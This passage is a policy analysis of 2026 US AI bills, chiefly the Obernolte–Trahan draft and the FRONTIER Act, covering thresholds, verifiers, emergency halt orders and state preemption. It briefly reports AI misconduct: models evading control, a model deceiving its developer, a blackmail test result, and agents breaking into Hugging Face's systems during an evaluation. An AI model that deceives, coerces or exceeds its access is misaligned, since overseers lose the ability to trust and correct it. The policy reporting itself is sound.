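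The part on frontier models departs much further from the task force's approach. The task force had wanted each field's regulator to handle AI in that field and Congress to proceed in small steps. The draft would put duties directly on the developers of the largest models, regardless of how the models were used. Obernolte kept some of his earlier caution, since the disclosure and reporting duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

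The U.S. House draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A model could create a "catastrophic risk" by evading control or by giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could also do so by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In December 2024, Obernolte's task force had called advanced AI cyberattacks largely speculative.

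A large developer would have to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for severe risks. The plan would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the developer would assess a model against them when deciding whether to release it or use it internally. This is about half of the capabilities-based regime that the senators had proposed. The law would still use computing power to determine which models it covers, and each developer would set its own capability thresholds.

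The draft does not define AGI or superintelligence, and the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office mentions neither. Yet the draft would have officials do much of what the roadmap requested. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would track progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence" and report every year on security-relevant capabilities that AI systems had or were "plausibly expected to possess" in the coming years. The senators had wanted such an assessment but proposed no funding or deadline for it. If AGI were close, CAISI could hardly write an honest report without discussing it.

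The workforce provisions would produce a different kind of evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a prize competition for tests of how well AI can automate particular tasks and occupations. The Labor Department would pick at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and forecast a range for employment in them two, four and eight years ahead. A good test of how many occupations AI can automate is also a fair measure of progress towards AGI, at least on Rounds's definition, which requires ability at most cognitive tasks, though the sponsors presented these provisions as labour statistics.

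### The three-year override of state law

For three years, the draft would override, or *preempt*, state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still apply general laws, hear ordinary lawsuits and regulate how people use AI.

A state could still regulate what a hospital does with a model, but could not write special rules for how a developer trains one. This matters for AGI because Bengio and Russell had warned senators about failures that begin in training. Only the federal government would have power over those, and its rules would be temporary. Developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks, so if the override began as soon as the draft became law, the public would have federal frameworks for about two of the three years without state ones.

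The case for the override is that developers train one model for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules could conflict, and the strictest state would in effect set national policy. This is a serious argument for a single standard, but only if the federal standard is at least as good as the state rules it replaces. According to Roll Call, Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the provision, and Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, noted early opposition from some groups.

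### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The same six members introduced the frontier part as a separate bill on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the bill as part of the broader June framework, but the sponsors had changed a lot of the text in seven weeks. The table compares the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

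| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | The same, and officials may only raise it |
| Who must publish a risk plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | The same developers | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
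| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model deceiving its own developer | Not listed as an incident | Listed, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Government power to halt a model | Court orders against developers that break the rules | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws overridden | All that target model development, for three years | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

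The last row is easy to misread. The July bill is kinder to the states in scope, but its override is permanent.

The most important addition is the emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In a real emergency, the Secretary could issue the order without warning. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless it excluded them. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison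 for up to ten years.

Russell had asked senators in July 2023 for a mandatory kill switch, and this is the closest any of the main House documents comes to one. But it relies on legal orders, so it works only while the developer can still obey them. It also depends on one political appointee. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on orders but could not issue or block them. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The power might go unused under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

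The 2023 debate was about licensing AI companies, but the July bill would license the organisations that check them. The largest developers would each hire an *independent verification organisation* and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least twice a year, the verifier would tell the government whether the developer's precautions were adequate. If new capabilities made an earlier verdict wrong, the verifier would have seven days to report it. This reporting requirement is a true capability trigger because it depends on what a model turns out to be able to do, and officials don't have to predict the capability in advance.

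Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, a weakness familiar from accounting, where clients choose and pay their auditors. The sponsors tried to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. But verifiers would be protected from nearly all lawsuits, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they risked.

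The scheme would also start slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in December 2026, every large laboratory might not have a verifier until mid-2028. That is more than a year after early 2027, the date by which Jack Clark had told the House that "powerful AI" might arrive.

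### How the bill would treat a system close to AGI

The July bill does not name AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research. A system close to AGI would almost certainly exceed the bill's computing threshold today, but that may change as efficiency improves. The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. If a developer in 2029 needed just 10²⁵ operations to build a model as dangerous as one that took 10²⁶ in 2026, officials would have a good reason to lower the threshold but could not do so.

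A second problem is that the verifiers' standard would allow more risk the more valuable AGI looks. The sponsors define an acceptable level of precaution as one that ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is sensible for a vaccine or a bridge, but the expected benefits of AGI are enormous. Russell had told senators that its cash value was at least $14 quadrillion. If a system had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 trillion, less than a thousandth of Russell's figure, so the system would pass on a purely financial reading. Verifiers might well refuse to reason like this, and the government could set minimum requirements for their assessments.

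Both texts make "loss of control" a reportable incident, but neither defines it. Hawley and Blumenthal had defined it very broadly. Obernolte and Trahan left developers to decide what it covers, at least until officials write rules. A company that does not want to file a report can argue that its agents merely went too far in carrying out their assigned task.

The clause on deception exempts deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, so Anthropic would not have to report a result like that of the blackmail experiment Clark described to the House. The exemption is probably wise, because developers who had to report every alarming test might run fewer tests. But it also means officials may not hear of the earliest evidence, which usually comes from tests.

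For anyone worried about AGI, the best feature of the July bill is that it covers internal use. Large developers would send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, normally every three months, and the verifiers and emergency orders would also apply to that use. A company that had automated its research might run its best model in-house for months before selling anything. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on release would not prevent this. The July bill would let the government stop it, but only after somebody had identified a catastrophic risk, and would not require the developer to disclose that its models were designing their own successors.

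### What changed the language

In 2023 Obernolte made fun of robots with red laser eyes, and in 2024 he thought longer-term threats could wait. His June 2026 draft listed a model evading control as one of the routes to catastrophe, and it also covered internal use. The July 2026 intrusion, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, does not explain this change, because it came after the draft.

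The draft followed pressure from the states and the White House. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places it just after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security. A state law gave members who wanted one national standard a reason to act, and they could hardly ask states to give up their safety rules without offering federal ones. The technical evidence had also changed, since the UK AI Security Institute had published its cyberattack results for Mythos Preview two months before the draft.

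The intrusion may explain some of the haste in July. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, and the shorter reporting deadline, the clause on deception and the emergency orders are all new. The sponsors could have made some of these changes quickly, but work on a detailed procedure for hearings and court review probably began before the attack.

The bill would have applied fairly well to the intrusion. OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. The June draft would have allowed 15 days. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have had to find that the agents were about to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

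The effect on other members is clearer. Hawley and Blumenthal cited rogue agents when they pressed for a vote in September. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents, including cases of misaligned behaviour, within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than the one in the July bill, but the letter has no legal force, and its signatories were in the minority at the time.

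The public warnings from AI company employees in September had a more immediate effect. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to postpone the coming recess until the House passed AI safeguards.

### The rival answers of September 2026

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley was still promoting his testing bill. But Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote.

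Sanders's bill, which has a House companion from Greg Casar of Texas, is the most drastic. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Obernolte's bills, until a federal review process is running. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

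This answers whether anyone should build such a system, a question that the roadmap and the House report both avoided. A ban has an advantage over testing and reporting because it does not depend on officials noticing the danger in time. But it needs a much more precise definition of superintelligence than a study does, because a prosecutor must prove that somebody built it or tried to. Before the system exists, the evidence may consist mostly of forecasts. The computing threshold avoids that difficulty, but it also covers some harmless models. An American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so its supporters need either an international agreement or a good argument that racing is worse than falling behind.

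Companies would have to do much less to comply with a kill switch requirement, and Lieu had introduced a similar one in the House in July. Few people would defend a developer that could not turn off its own product, but Bengio had already warned senators not to count on being able to unplug a dangerous system.

Johnson's warning against smothering American innovation is strongest against Sanders's proposed pause, which would halt work at every leading laboratory. It is much weaker against the July bill, which would not require a start-up to have a risk plan until it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The president's position mattered more than the details of any bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. By 16 September, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety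 window is closing* (2026) that the chance of action before the election had essentially gone.

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

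That figure is weak evidence about AGI, because the question combined AI with data centres. The law firm says voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, while Landes says there were roughly 45 measures on the ballot and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes argues that the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, nevertheless responded to the result by calling for a pause on advanced AI, a cabinet department to regulate it and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

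Obernolte wanted to act before his party lost the House. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Republicans hoped to pass his summer bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. The version it describes includes $100 million a year for CAISI, which matches the June draft but not the July bill.

According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was instead rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

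That last change may prove more useful than a definition of AGI, because a company can find out how much of the work on its next model is being done by its current one, while nobody can say exactly when a system becomes AGI. Self-improvement was also the red line Mark Beall described to Nathaniel Moran in June 2025. Moran now co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Its members, more than two dozen so far, plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

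On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for households from the energy costs of data centres. Members of both parties were also trying to use the defence act for fiscal year 2027 to limit chip sales to China, with support from Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. After a dispute over Nvidia's exports, the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing for 3 December at which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to testify.

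Democrats had not decided who should handle AI in the new Congress. Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. He lost the leadership election to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer had not given his view of the idea. The dispute matters for AGI because the roadmap had left the subject to "the relevant committees" and none had taken it up. A select committee would make somebody responsible, but unless the House gave it power over legislation, it could only investigate and recommend, like the committee on China.

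Maria Cantwell, who was in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, already wanted enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan had drafted a separate bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system did something that would be illegal for a person. The National Law Review reports that Democrats still disagreed about licensing, liability and taxes, and that some wanted AI firms to operate under federal charters, as banks do.

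Even if Democrats were united, they would have to win over at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto from Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. It is easier to attach a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which is how the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI was created.
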